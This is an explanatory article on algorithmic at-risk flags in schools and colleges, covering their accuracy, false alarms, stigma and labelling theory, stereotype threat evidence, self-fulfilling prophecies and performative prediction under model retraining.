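# Labelling people as at risk: stigma, self-fulfilling effects and the wording of algorithmic risk flags

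## What is an at-risk flag, and how is it supposed to help or harm?

An at-risk flag is a mark that an institution puts against a person's name because that person is predicted to have a raised chance of a bad outcome. Schools flag pupils who may not graduate, colleges flag students who may drop out, and employment services flag newly jobless people who may stay out of work for a long time. Institutions usually use the flags to decide who gets help. Most of the research comes from education, where early warning systems produce the flags. These systems use student records to predict who will fail, drop out or graduate late, so that staff can act sooner.

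An accurate flag is useless if nobody acts on it. A flag based on a poor forecast can still do some good if the help that follows would benefit almost anyone. The flag itself may also do harm, even when the forecast and the help are good, by changing how other people treat the flagged person or how that person sees themselves.

### From "potential dropout" to risk score

In the 1960s American educators wrote about the "potential dropout", a pupil whom teachers and counsellors were supposed to identify early from signs such as poor attendance and failing grades. The phrase turned an event that had not happened into a kind of trait of the pupil. "At risk" spread after 1983, when a federal commission published *A Nation at Risk*. The title referred to the country, which the commission thought was losing ground to its competitors because its schools had become mediocre. Within a few years people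 were applying the phrase to individual children.

The report also influenced how schools use data. According to *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021), the report led to a long period in which government funding for schools depended largely on test results. The reasoning was that schools must measure the gaps between groups of students before they can direct resources at closing them. An early warning system applies much the same reasoning to individual students.

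The first widely used systems were simple. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) describes the "Chicago Model", in which an analyst combined a student's attendance, behaviour and course performance in the first year of high school to judge whether the student was on track to graduate. Later developers replaced the analyst with machine learning, added many more variables and got significantly better predictions. Their models now score millions of learners.

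Early warning systems spread quickly through U.S. schools. Most state and district systems were only a year or two old in 2011, according to Education Week (2011). By 2014–15, 52 per cent of public high schools had one, according to a national survey that the U.S. Department of Education published in 2016. Education Week (2024) reported that 70 per cent of school districts had one in 2023–24, making it their most common response to chronic absenteeism, which means missing at least a tenth of school days. That survey covered 190 districts, according to K-12 Dive. In June 2025, 62 per cent of public schools used a screening tool that runs through student data to identify those at risk, according to federal survey results reprinted in Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025). NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs these monthly surveys of principals, treats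 them as experimental, though the sample represents all public schools. The three percentages do not show a trend because the first covers high schools, the second districts and the third public schools of every level.

Figures for colleges are less reliable. The *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) found that 72 per cent of colleges used early alert tools and 54 per cent used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students, while 17 per cent used no predictive analytics for student success. Only 130 officers answered, a response rate of 6 per cent. Older estimates vary with the question asked. *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which 89 per cent of respondents used predictive analytics for some purpose, and a 2019 estimate that about a third of four-year institutions had contracts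 with commercial vendors for it.

### From records to action

The process starts with records that the institution already holds. The U.S. Department of Education found that, among high schools with an early warning system in 2014–15, 92 per cent used attendance, 91 per cent course grades and 79 per cent disciplinary incidents. Some also included homelessness (44 per cent), involvement with the criminal justice system (43 per cent) and pregnancy or parenthood (31 per cent). Vasquez and colleagues review research on college models that use activity in course software and card swipes at the gym or library, and on one vendor whose models often included race, gender and age.

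In a statistical system, a program analyses the records of past students whose outcomes the school already knows. It works out how strongly each pattern in those records was associated with dropping out, then applies those weights to current students' records to produce a risk score, usually an estimated probability. A recent example is the Absence Forecast, a free tool from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. A district enters each student's monthly attendance from the previous year, along with details such as grade level and eligibility for subsidised lunches, and the tool estimates the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the student will become chronically absent (Peetz Stephens, 2026, *A New Tool Can Predict Absenteeism*).

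Somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score, say 37 per cent, counts as "at risk", and the choice may depend more on how many students the staff can handle than on any natural break in the scores. Students above the threshold get a category or a colour. Wisconsin's statewide system, for instance, sorts students into low, moderate and high risk. This step loses a good deal of information, because if the threshold for "high" is 30 per cent, a student at 31 and a student at 90 get the same label.

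The choice of model also affects who is flagged. Bird, Castleman and colleagues (Education Next, 2021) ran six models on the records of 331,254 community college students in Virginia. They measured accuracy by pairing a student who graduated with one who did not, and counting how often the model gave the graduate the better score. All six models did so in 88 to 90 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. But of the students the simplest model rated as high risk, one of the more complex models gave only 60 per cent the same rating.

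In high schools in 2014–15, the person mainly responsible for checking the flags was an administrator in 34 per cent of cases and a counsellor in another 34 per cent. Student support teams and teachers made up most of the rest. Weekly checks were the most common. Parents and students tend to find out later, often in a meeting.

When a student was flagged, schools most often held a meeting of teachers and administrators (85 per cent of schools), met with parents (83 per cent) or wrote a plan for the student (82 per cent). Fewer required tutoring (61 per cent) or assigned an adult mentor (37 per cent) or a case manager (30 per cent). Half of the schools said they only sometimes or rarely coordinated the system with their other services for struggling students. So the adults around a student reliably learn that the student is at risk, but extra teaching or a mentor follows much less reliably.

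### How a useful flag can be wrong about most people

In an invented school district of 1,000 students, 100 will not graduate. The district's system flags 150 students, of whom 45 do not graduate and 105 do. Those 105 are false alarms, meaning flagged people for whom the predicted bad outcome does not occur. They make up 70 per cent of all flags.

The flag still carries information. Of the 150 flagged students, 45 (30 per cent) fail to graduate, compared with 55 of the 850 students without a flag (about 6.5 per cent). A counsellor who can see only 150 students will meet 45 future non-graduates by following the flags and would expect to meet 15 by choosing students at random. Most flagged students still graduate because not graduating is uncommon to begin with, and even four or five times a small risk is well below one half.

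Moving the threshold swaps one kind of mistake for another. Suppose the same system could be set more strictly or more loosely:

| Students flagged | Flagged and do not graduate | False alarms | False alarms as share of flags | Non-graduates with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 |
| 150 | 45 | 105 | 70% | 55 |
| 300 | 65 | 235 | 78% | 35 |

When 70 per cent of flagged students go on to graduate, whether the flag is seriously misleading depends on how people read it. It is correct if they take it to mean "three in ten students with records like this do not graduate", but wrong more than twice as often as it is right if they take it to mean "this student will not graduate". A red box or the bare words "at risk" do little to rule out the second reading. Counts of false alarms also include students who were heading for failure and graduated because the help worked, along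 with those who never needed help.

The overall accuracy that developers quote is not enough to judge a system by either, because a system that flags nobody can also score highly. In the invented district, the system sorts 840 of the 1,000 students correctly, or 84 per cent, but one that flagged nobody would be right about 900 of them. The Absence Forecast was correct 88 to 92 per cent of the time in tests. K-12 Dive reports an estimate that about 19 per cent of American students were chronically absent in 2023–24, so a forecast that no student would be chronically absent would have been correct about 81 per cent of the time. The tool probably does improve on that, but by much less than its accuracy figure suggests.

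### The case for flagging

The argument for at-risk flags starts with the shortage of advisers, tutors and mentors, particularly at the open-access colleges where most poorer students enrol. Someone will decide who gets their time whether or not there is a model, and without one, help tends to go to students who ask for it or cause trouble. Marcia Davis of Johns Hopkins University, who has evaluated several early warning systems, told Education Week (2024) that educators usually already know about the students with many warning signs. Davis thinks the data are more useful for finding students who are "quietly struggling", provided that coaches help teachers to use the data.

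An at-risk flag can also bring help earlier. Nat Malkus, one of the developers of the Absence Forecast, told Peetz Stephens that a school relying on the current year's attendance has to wait until about October to see who has a problem. With last year's records, the school can call home in the first week, before the absences pile up. This is a strong argument for flags when the help is a friendly phone call, because a false alarm then takes up a few minutes and perhaps causes some puzzlement. The argument is weaker when the help is a compulsory course that keeps a student out of something better.

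### Three routes to harm

Critics allege that a flag can harm students by changing how other people treat them. A teacher who sees it may expect less of the student, explain less or call on them less often, and an adviser may steer them towards an easier programme. Some of this would be deliberate and well meant. Several of the scholars whom Vasquez and colleagues cite also warn that students predicted to fail could find it harder to get into a university or a demanding course, so a tool meant to help them would limit their opportunities.

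A flag may also harm students by changing how they see themselves. Bird and colleagues, in Education Next, worry that it could weaken a student's sense of belonging on campus, which matters for staying enrolled, and could confirm doubts that some students already have. This burden would fall more heavily on Black students, whose average grade in the Virginia data was 2.13, against 2.63 for everyone else. A model that uses grades therefore gives them a higher predicted risk of not graduating even when race is not an input. Removing demographic variables from the models left their accuracy virtually unchanged. Madaio and colleagues class this sort of injury as a harm of representation, meaning damage to how people are portrayed and regarded. They distinguish it from harms of allocation, in which someone loses a place or a service. Audits that compare a model's error rates across groups test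 for harms of allocation and can miss harms of representation.

The last route is the record, which may remain after the situation that produced it has changed. A new teacher who opens a student's file can still see a flag from a bad ninth grade a year later. How easily a student can get the flag removed depends partly on what went into the score. A student can improve their attendance within a month but can't change their race or home language. Baker and colleagues give this as one reason to keep demographic variables out of the predictors and use them only to check that a model is fair.

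These routes to harm are plausible but so far only possibilities. Each needs evidence that the flag itself caused the harm, and that evidence is hard to get.

### Separating the label from the help

A flag's effect is the difference between how students fare with it and how the same students would have fared without it. Comparing flagged students with the others doesn't measure this. In the invented district, flagged students do far worse, but the system picked them because they were likely to do worse. A flag can change outcomes in two ways. The label effect is the change in a person's outcome caused by being categorised, apart from any help given. The support effect is the change caused by the help that follows a flag.

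The support that follows a flag and the label itself can have opposite effects. Suppose that 70 per cent of flagged students would graduate if left alone, that tutoring adds 8 percentage points and that the label takes away 3. An evaluator finds that 75 per cent graduate and correctly reports a success. Nobody notices that the same tutoring without the label would have produced a rate of 78 per cent, or that the rate has fallen to 67 per cent at a neighbouring school that copied the flags but could not afford the tutors.

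Researchers often estimate such effects with a regression discontinuity, a study design that compares people just above and just below a cut-off. If students are flagged at a risk score of 30 per cent, those at 29 and 31 have nearly the same records, and a day's absence may have decided which of them was flagged. The researcher plots later outcomes against the score. Graduation rates should fall smoothly as risk rises, so a sudden jump or drop at 30 is probably caused by the flag, as long as nobody adjusted scores to move students across the cut-off and no other programme uses the same one.

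The jump measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the cut-off. If flagged students get a tutor and the others do not, it combines the effects of the label and the support, and a result of zero could mean that neither has an effect or that the two cancel out. The design isolates the effect of the label only if students on both sides get the same help, or none. The result also applies only to people near the cut-off. The flag may be news to every teacher of a student at 31 per cent, but a student at 80 per cent has probably been discussed in several meetings already, so a study of students around 30 per cent cannot show how another warning would affect that student.

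## When does a risk category become a stigma?

Long before schools had risk scores, sociologists studied what happens to people after an institution puts them in a category, mostly in cases of crime and mental illness. Their ideas, known as labelling theory, lie behind many of the claims that at-risk flags do harm.

### From deviance to stigma

Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that an act becomes deviant only when people with the authority to make and enforce rules treat it that way. Two teenagers may both steal sweets, but only the one the police take to court becomes a delinquent. Edwin Lemert had already described how such a reaction could change behaviour. He called the original rule-breaking primary deviance, which can have many causes and often has no lasting effect. Secondary deviance begins when people organise their lives around others' reactions to them. A pupil who first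 skipped school to earn money may go on skipping it because the teachers now treat them as a truant and the only pupils who welcome them are truants too.

At-risk flags fit Becker's labelling theory imperfectly. Becker's delinquent is at least alleged to have done something, whereas a student is flagged only for resembling earlier students who dropped out. Staff also don't usually mean the flag as a condemnation. In *Exploring the "At-Risk" Student Label Through the Perspectives of Higher Education Professionals*, Dix, Lail and colleagues (2020) apply Becker's theory to an American university but acknowledge that the term often refers to students who may well succeed with proper support.

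Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), defined a stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". He distinguished people whose attribute others already know about from people who can still hide it. Everyone can see who is in a remedial class. A flag in a file that only advisers can open is easier to hide, though the student may not know the flag exists.

Later sociologists objected that Goffman had neglected social structure. In 2001 Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed a definition of stigma that requires four elements to occur together. People pick out a difference and name it (labelling), connect the name with bad qualities (stereotyping) and treat the people they have labelled as "them" and not "us" (separation). The labelled people then lose standing or opportunities (status loss and discrimination). For example, people who associate schizophrenia with danger want to keep more distance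 from those with the diagnosis, who may end up isolated.

Link and Phelan added that all this amounts to stigma only when the people doing the labelling have power over the people they label. Psychiatric patients may call their doctors "pill pushers", think them cold and avoid them, but this doesn't make doctors a stigmatised group, because patients don't control doctors' jobs or freedom. Schools easily meet this condition because they decide what counts as risk, keep the records and control who gets into which course.

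### The four elements in a college risk system

Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization* that all four elements occur when colleges predict which students will fail. They draw on existing literature and present no new data. In their account, labelling starts well before a flag appears, when developers decide what "risk" means and which records to use. A count of library visits, for example, marks a student as a high or low user whatever the reason for the visits. Stereotyping enters with the word "risk", which they regard as deficit language because it places the problem in the person and not in, say, an underfunded school. If a model also treats race or low income as a risk factor, the student's background starts to look like a defect.

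Andalibi and colleagues' main examples of separation are remedial or "bridging" classes, advice to switch to a less demanding subject, and dashboards that show students a red, yellow or green light. A student who sees a red light will wonder what makes them different from their classmates. Students who haven't been told they are flagged may work it out when the college makes them, but not their friends, attend extra advising sessions. Status loss covers worse treatment by staff and other students, closer monitoring and less freedom to choose courses. Andalibi and colleagues also describe a loop in which flagged students come to share the low opinion others have of them, then withdraw or put themselves down in front of others, which invites more stigma.

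Most of this could apply to a counsellor with a handwritten list, but Andalibi and colleagues think that an algorithm adds a technical source of stigma to the social ones. Developers can build a stereotype into a system through their choice of data, and it is hard to contest if nobody outside can see how the system works. Predictions may also give a college a new way to manage or exclude people. Andalibi and colleagues quote an earlier paper on using predictions to reduce the "waste of public funds spent on students who subsequently fail". They call stigma produced this way "algorithmic stigma" and distinguish it from harms of allocation and harms of representation, because it arises only when all four elements are present together.

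This list is a useful guide to what to look for, but it is weak evidence that those things happen. Colleges used placement tests to fill remedial classes long before they had predictive models, so the algorithm is not solely responsible for the effects of those classes. Many of the other steps are described only as things that "can" or "may" follow. A flag that prompts an adviser to send a friendly message about tutoring, and that nobody else sees, may label a student without leading to any of the other steps.

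A researcher could test whether a flag leads to stereotyping by giving teachers the same student file with and without the flag and asking what they think of the student. A lower estimate of the student's chance of graduating would not be enough to show stereotyping. In the invented district described earlier, 90 per cent of all students graduate, compared with 70 per cent of flagged students, so a teacher who lowers their estimate from 90 to 70 per cent has understood the flag correctly. Concluding that the student is lazy would be stereotyping, because the data contain nothing about laziness.

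Evidence of separation would be flagged students ending up in different classes from unflagged students with nearly the same scores. Evidence of status loss would be flagged students getting fewer recommendations, fewer places on demanding courses or less attention from teachers than those unflagged students.

### What students report about the label

Perez's Boston College dissertation, *Quantifying the effects of the 'at-risk' label*, provides some of the most direct evidence on the words "at risk". Perez ran three online studies with 256 low-income Black and Hispanic students who were the first in their families to go to college, and 317 white students who were neither low-income nor first-generation. The low-income students were significantly more likely to report that people had given them deficit labels such as "at-risk" or "underprepared". In both groups, the labels came most often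 from the instructors and advisers who were supposed to help them.

Students who reported more of these experiences also tended to have a lower opinion of themselves academically, a weaker sense of belonging and more negative feelings. The pattern also held among the white students, so it does not simply reflect a difference between the two groups.

The same pattern could appear even if the labels had no effect. Poor marks lead to conversations with advisers about risk, and they also make students doubt whether they belong. Memory may add to the association, because a student who already feels out of place may remember a clumsy remark that another student has forgotten, or hear criticism in a neutral one. Asking people how often they have been labelled can't separate these explanations from an effect of the label.

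The third study did randomly assign students, asking them to recall a time when someone had labelled them either "at-risk" or a "first-year student". Both groups then did an analytical task. Perez found no evidence that recalling the at-risk label hurt performance, but thought that problems with the recall exercise might explain the result.

That caution seems fair, because remembering an old label is much milder than receiving one in the third week of a course, and a student who has never been called at risk has no label to remember. Randomisation isolated the effect of the memory, so the comparison couldn't detect any lasting damage from the original label, which would have been present in both groups. The study therefore does little to show that the label is harmless, but it doesn't support the claim of harm either.

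### Stereotype threat

Perez was looking for an effect known as stereotype threat. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson proposed in 1995 that people who know of a negative stereotype about their group's ability may do worse on a difficult test because they worry about confirming it, even if they don't believe the stereotype. The worry is thought to use up some of the attention and working memory that the test requires. In one of the original experiments, Black students at Stanford did worse on hard verbal questions when told the questions measured ability than when told they were a problem-solving exercise. An at-risk flag might harm a Black student's performance in the same way if it reminds the student of the same stereotype.

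The evidence for the effect on women's mathematics scores now looks poor. *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known 2005 experiment eight times with 1,502 participants in all. In the original, women scored 0.82 standard deviations lower when they heard that a maths test would measure gender differences, but that estimate came from only 45 participants. Among the 822 women in the replications, the drop was 0.006 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes a drop of more than about 0.15 unlikely. Women scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than men overall, but the way the researchers described the test made no difference to that gap.

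An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments, had similar results. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, it found that the effect ranged from negligible to small under conditions like those of a real exam. Blatant reminders, such as telling women that women usually do worse, had stronger effects than subtle ones, but hardly anyone hears such a statement before a real exam. A message telling a student that they are likely to fail may be just as blatant, though it is about the student rather than their group.

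Defenders of stereotype threat theory think its critics are testing the wrong thing. Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), argues that feeling threatened is different from performing badly. Murphy, a former doctoral student of Steele's, expects scores to suffer only when the test is very hard, the result matters and the situation brings the stereotype to mind. On an easy test, people may do better than usual because they want to prove the stereotype wrong. Murphy also thinks that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s, and cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects for race persist.

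Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on stereotype threat and now doubts it, replied that a theory about gaps in test scores seemed to have become one about "how people feel in uncomfortable rooms". Murphy's conditions are reasonable, but they are little help if researchers raise them only after a study has failed. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication, centres on whether researchers can use the theory to specify in advance when performance should suffer.

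It is still unclear whether stereotype threat lowers Black students' performance, a question that matters more for at-risk flags. In experiments at a historically Black university, Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. But Black students may feel less threatened there than at most other universities, so this result may not apply to a mostly white campus.

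A much larger test is nearly finished. For *PSA005*, the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories, planned to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. The researchers chose three procedures meant to increase threat and three meant to reduce it, and they use incoming results to find the versions that produce the strongest evidence of an effect. A null result would therefore be hard to blame on a poor choice of procedures. More than 2,500 students at over 20 universities took part, according to *The Challenges and Payoffs of In-Person Big-Team Science*. Eftekhari (2026) reported in the network's newsletter, *2026-August*, that the team was still finishing the manuscript in August 2026.

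Even a clear result will settle only part of the question about flags, because these experiments measure performance on a single test shortly after a reminder about a group, while a flag concerns one student and may stay on file for years. In a comment under Murphy's essay, one of Steele's early collaborators points out that Steele first wrote about Black students' achievement and dropout throughout their schooling, and later about test scores. That earlier idea is more relevant to flags, which are meant to prevent dropout, but it is much harder to test in a laboratory. For now, stereotype threat is a weak basis for claiming that flags lower performance. Flags could still harm students in other ways, for instance by changing their teachers' behaviour.

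### How staff and students understand the words

Interviews can show what people take a label to mean, though they cannot measure its effect. Dix and colleagues interviewed eight staff members at one university and got several definitions of "at-risk". One adviser counted students with low grades and those who had not chosen a subject. A lecturer counted those who did not come to class, and a financial aid counsellor included students short of money and members of religious, sexual and racial minorities. The university had no shared definition, so one office could consider a student at risk when another did not. A statistical system with a single threshold would at least avoid that inconsistency.

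Four of the eight interviewees clearly disliked the term. The adviser avoided it in front of students, although the university still used it about them. The counsellor worried that staff who classify students begin to see each one as "a model of the category" and assume that all of them need the same coaching. Here someone who works with the label is describing stereotyping fairly exactly. But all eight said that every student could succeed, which would be surprising if the label had taught them to expect failure. However, the interviewers were colleagues who already knew them, and few people would tell a colleague that some of their students were hopeless.

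Ravhuhali, Mboweni and Nendauni (2026), in *Hidden Discourses and Implications of "At-Risk" and "Underprepared" Labels*, asked new lecturers at a South African university similar questions, and 15 answered. Several thought the labels stigmatised students, but two defended them as a way to identify people who need serious support. One lecturer rejected the labels as "educationally meaningless" but still expressed a low opinion of the students, writing in another answer that underprepared students "cannot function independently".

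The researchers also asked the lecturers how they would feel if someone gave them these labels. Most expected to feel hurt, offended or unwanted. One thought the labels would spur people to prove the doubters wrong, and another would accept a label if help came with it. But the lecturers had done well enough at university to teach there, and were imagining how it might feel to struggle.

Students worry more about what others will do with the information. The Hechinger Report covered a panel of students from Macomb Community College in Michigan, who feared that a prediction would reach their teachers before they had a chance to make an impression, and would follow them long after they had improved. They also objected that they often could not see the data. "We don't know who is choosing it and who is pulling the strings," said Adrian Manzano-Anzures, one of the panellists. The panellists may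 not be typical, because they had been studying the subject in class with professors who had written critically about predictive software. However, some students in Wisconsin have voiced similar worries about their state's system.

Their fear of being written off had some basis. About a year earlier, the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland had suggested finding weak students with a survey and persuading them to leave. That plan would have involved literal separation and loss of status, whatever the university called the students.

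### Why some people reject the label

Self-stigma means accepting a negative stereotype as true of oneself and losing self-esteem or confidence as a result. This can happen to a flagged student only if they learn or guess that the flag exists, know what people think of at-risk students, agree with that view and then apply it to themselves. Stereotype threat requires only that people know the stereotype.

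In 2002, the psychologists Patrick Corrigan and Amy Watson tried to explain why people with mental illness react so differently to the same stigma. They thought it depended largely on whether people see the stereotype as legitimate. People who accept the stereotype tend to lose self-esteem. Among those who reject it, people who identify strongly with the stigmatised group tend to become angry, while the rest tend to be indifferent.

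How a student would react to a risk score is hard to predict. The score comes from the student's own attendance and marks, which makes it harder to dismiss than one teacher's prejudice. But students who don't know how it was calculated, like those on the Macomb panel, have good reason to distrust it. Few people are likely to identify with "at-risk students" as a group, so anger is probably more common when students take the flag as a judgement on their race or class. Beliefs about learning may also matter. Perez found some evidence that labelling experiences did less harm to students who believed more strongly that they could improve their academic ability, though this too could have other explanations.

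Students often have good reason to reject the label, since most flagged students may well graduate, as they do in the invented district. But students who take a flag as an insult, including some who will not graduate, may also turn down the tutoring that comes with it.

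## How can a prediction help to cause what it predicts?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to cause the outcome it predicts. Merton (1948) illustrated the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Anyone who believes the rumour has good reason to withdraw their money before others do. Banks don't keep enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived.

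The sociologist Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. The belief has to be false at the start, but this is hard to see afterwards. If a false rumour that a bank is insolvent starts a run that closes it, anyone who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof. Merton's main examples were about race. White American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. This also shut Black workers out of many jobs, so they often had little choice but to take work during strikes, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton thought exclusion was the cause because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions admitted Black workers.

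Merton also mentions a student who is so sure of failing an exam that they spend more time worrying than studying. An at-risk flag could have the same effect on a student, or it could lead a teacher to give up on them. But this can happen only if somebody believes the flag and acts on it, and if the student's results depend on those actions. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* sets out much the same conditions for doctors' predictions.

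A risk score is harder to call false than the rumour about the bank, because a student given a 30 per cent chance of failing will either fail or pass, and neither result proves the forecast wrong. The forecast is false in Merton's sense if, among many students with that score, a percentage other than 30 would have failed without the flag.

### A small model of a flag's effects

Suppose that a system gives each student in a group a 30 per cent chance of failing, and the school flags them all. Let *p* be the percentage who would fail if nobody labelled or helped them. Let *h* be the label effect, measured as the percentage points that it adds to the failure rate, and *s* the support effect, measured as the points that it takes off. The failure rate among the flagged students is then:

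*p* + *h* − *s*

If the label spurred students on, *h* would be negative. The school observes only the total, and very different situations can produce the same total:

| What happened | *p* | *h* | *s* | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag changed nothing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Support cancelled out the harm done by the label | 30 | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| The label caused a third of the failures | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30% |
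| Support halved the failure rate | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15% |

The 30 per cent forecast looks exactly right in three of the four rows. In one of those three, the school is paying for tutors who only undo the harm done by the label. As many students fail as would have without the flag, but they may not be the same students.

Where *p* is 20, the flag is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. The forecast might have been too high because the developers used records from before the school improved its teaching. Only 20 in 100 students would now fail if left alone, but the flag causes another 10 to fail, which raises the rate to the forecast 30 in 100. The developers can then point to the result as proof that the forecast was right, just as the people who spread the rumour about the bank could.

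Merton called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy". *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) uses school early warning systems as an example. If a model correctly identifies students who are likely to fail, and the school then helps them to pass, the model appears inaccurate. If that support halves the failure rate, the model will have predicted twice as many failures as there were.

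Hospitals have the same difficulty. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which doctors treated more of the patients a model had marked as high-risk. The model's measured accuracy fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, even though the model was as good as before. An administrator who looked only at accuracy could easily scrap the most successful programme in the table and keep the harmful one.

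### What happens when developers retrain the model

Developers often update a model with newer records. Wisconsin, for instance, updated the models in its early warning system every year, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The new records eventually include students whom an earlier version flagged. This takes a while when the outcome is graduation, because a student flagged in seventh grade isn't due to graduate for about five years.

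Retraining doesn't correct a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. The new records show that 30 per cent of these students failed, so the updated model predicts 30 per cent again, and the school flags the next group too. The records don't show that the rate would have been 20 per cent without the flag.

The error can grow when the model is retrained. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives a 9 per cent chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from this patient and others like them, and they die. The retrained model then puts such patients' chance of survival at zero. Even if ECMO improves,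 the hospital won't find out that the treatment could now save some of them. A college that uses risk scores to keep students out of calculus likewise never learns how many of them would have passed.

Successful support leads to the opposite error. Suppose a school flags students whose predicted risk of failing is 25 per cent or more, and support lowers their failure rate from 30 to 15 per cent. The retrained model predicts 15 per cent, so the next group gets no flag and no help, and 30 per cent of them fail. After the model is retrained again, it predicts 30 per cent. If this cycle continues, every other group goes without help.

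Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) studied this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assumed that people with higher scores get more help and that help lowers risk. Under those conditions, repeatedly updating the model can make the scores swing between two values forever, or settle at values that "predict their own effect".

Risk scores can settle at a stable value as models are retrained. Suppose that 30 per cent of pupils would fail without support, and that support takes half a percentage point off the failure rate for every point of predicted risk. Successive models then predict 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75 per cent, and later ones get closer and closer to 20. A forecast of 20 per cent is correct because it brings just enough help to lower the rate from 30 to 20. But a new head teacher could easily mistake 20 per cent for the risk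 without help and cut the tutoring, and the rate would go back up to 30. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns of the same mistake in hospitals, where a retrained model may underestimate the danger to patients who don't get the treatment that earlier patients got.

Liley and colleagues discuss several remedies, including a hold-out set, a group of people whose scores nobody acts on. The outcomes in this group show what *p* is, but its members miss out on any help that works. The problem has already come up with a Scottish score for predicting emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of this score. Family doctors could already see the previous version and may have acted on it.

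### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it is how one makes a promise. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of such predictions. Standard machine learning assumes that the process that produces the data stays the same whichever model is in use. This is reasonable for predicting comets, which don't react to astronomers. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model:

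*Z* ∼ *D*(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's settings, such as how much weight it gives to attendance. *Z* is one person's record and outcome, and *D*(θ) is the distribution that *Z* comes from once people act on the model's predictions. If a school switches models, *D*(θ) may change even though the students are the same.

The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that result from using it. ("Risk" here means expected error and has nothing to do with a student's risk of failing.)

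PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* ∼ *D*(θ)

The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction was from one person's outcome, and E is the average over everyone. Changing θ affects both the predictions and the outcomes, so developers can reduce the error either by predicting people's behaviour better or by making that behaviour more predictable. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these "learning" and "steering".

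A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if no other model would have made better predictions on the data that resulted from using it:

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* ∼ *D*(θₛ)

The "arg min" is the value of θ that gives the lowest average error. Developers can try any θ, but they test each one on the same data, which come from *D*(θₛ). Retraining a stable model therefore produces the same model again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them.

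Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function meets certain mathematical conditions and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. A sharp threshold can violate the last condition, because a slight change in a score may decide whether a student gets any help.

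A stable model can still do harm. Suppose that 20 per cent of a group of students would fail without a flag and 30 per cent with one, and that the school flags anyone with a predicted risk of at least 25 per cent. If a model predicts 20 per cent for the group, the school flags no one and 20 per cent fail. If another model predicts 30 per cent, the school flags them all and 30 per cent fail. Both models are accurate and stable, but the second leads to 10 more failures per 100 students.

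The school's own data can't show whether another model would do better once in use. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that checking whether a model is stable is fairly easy, because it requires only the data that result from using that model. To compare it with another model, developers also need to know how people would respond to the other one.

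Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, however people react to them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. But predictions that are right on average may be useless. If a model gives every student a 50 per cent chance of failing and half of them fail, it is right on average but can't help the school decide whom to support.

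Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk doesn't solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe two equally large groups of students. Suppose that 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would fail without a forecast, and that each percentage point by which a forecast is above or below 50 moves the true rate a fifth of a point in the same direction.

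A model that predicts failure rates of 70 per cent for the weaker group of students and 30 per cent for the stronger group shifts the true rates to 74 and 26 per cent. After repeated retraining, the forecasts settle at 75 and 25 per cent, where they match the true rates. Exaggerated forecasts of about 83 and 17 per cent have a lower average squared error, because they push the true rates to about 77 and 23 per cent, and the wider gap makes it easier to predict who will fail. With these forecasts, about 7 more students in every 100 fail in the weaker group than with no forecast, and about 7 fewer fail in the stronger group.

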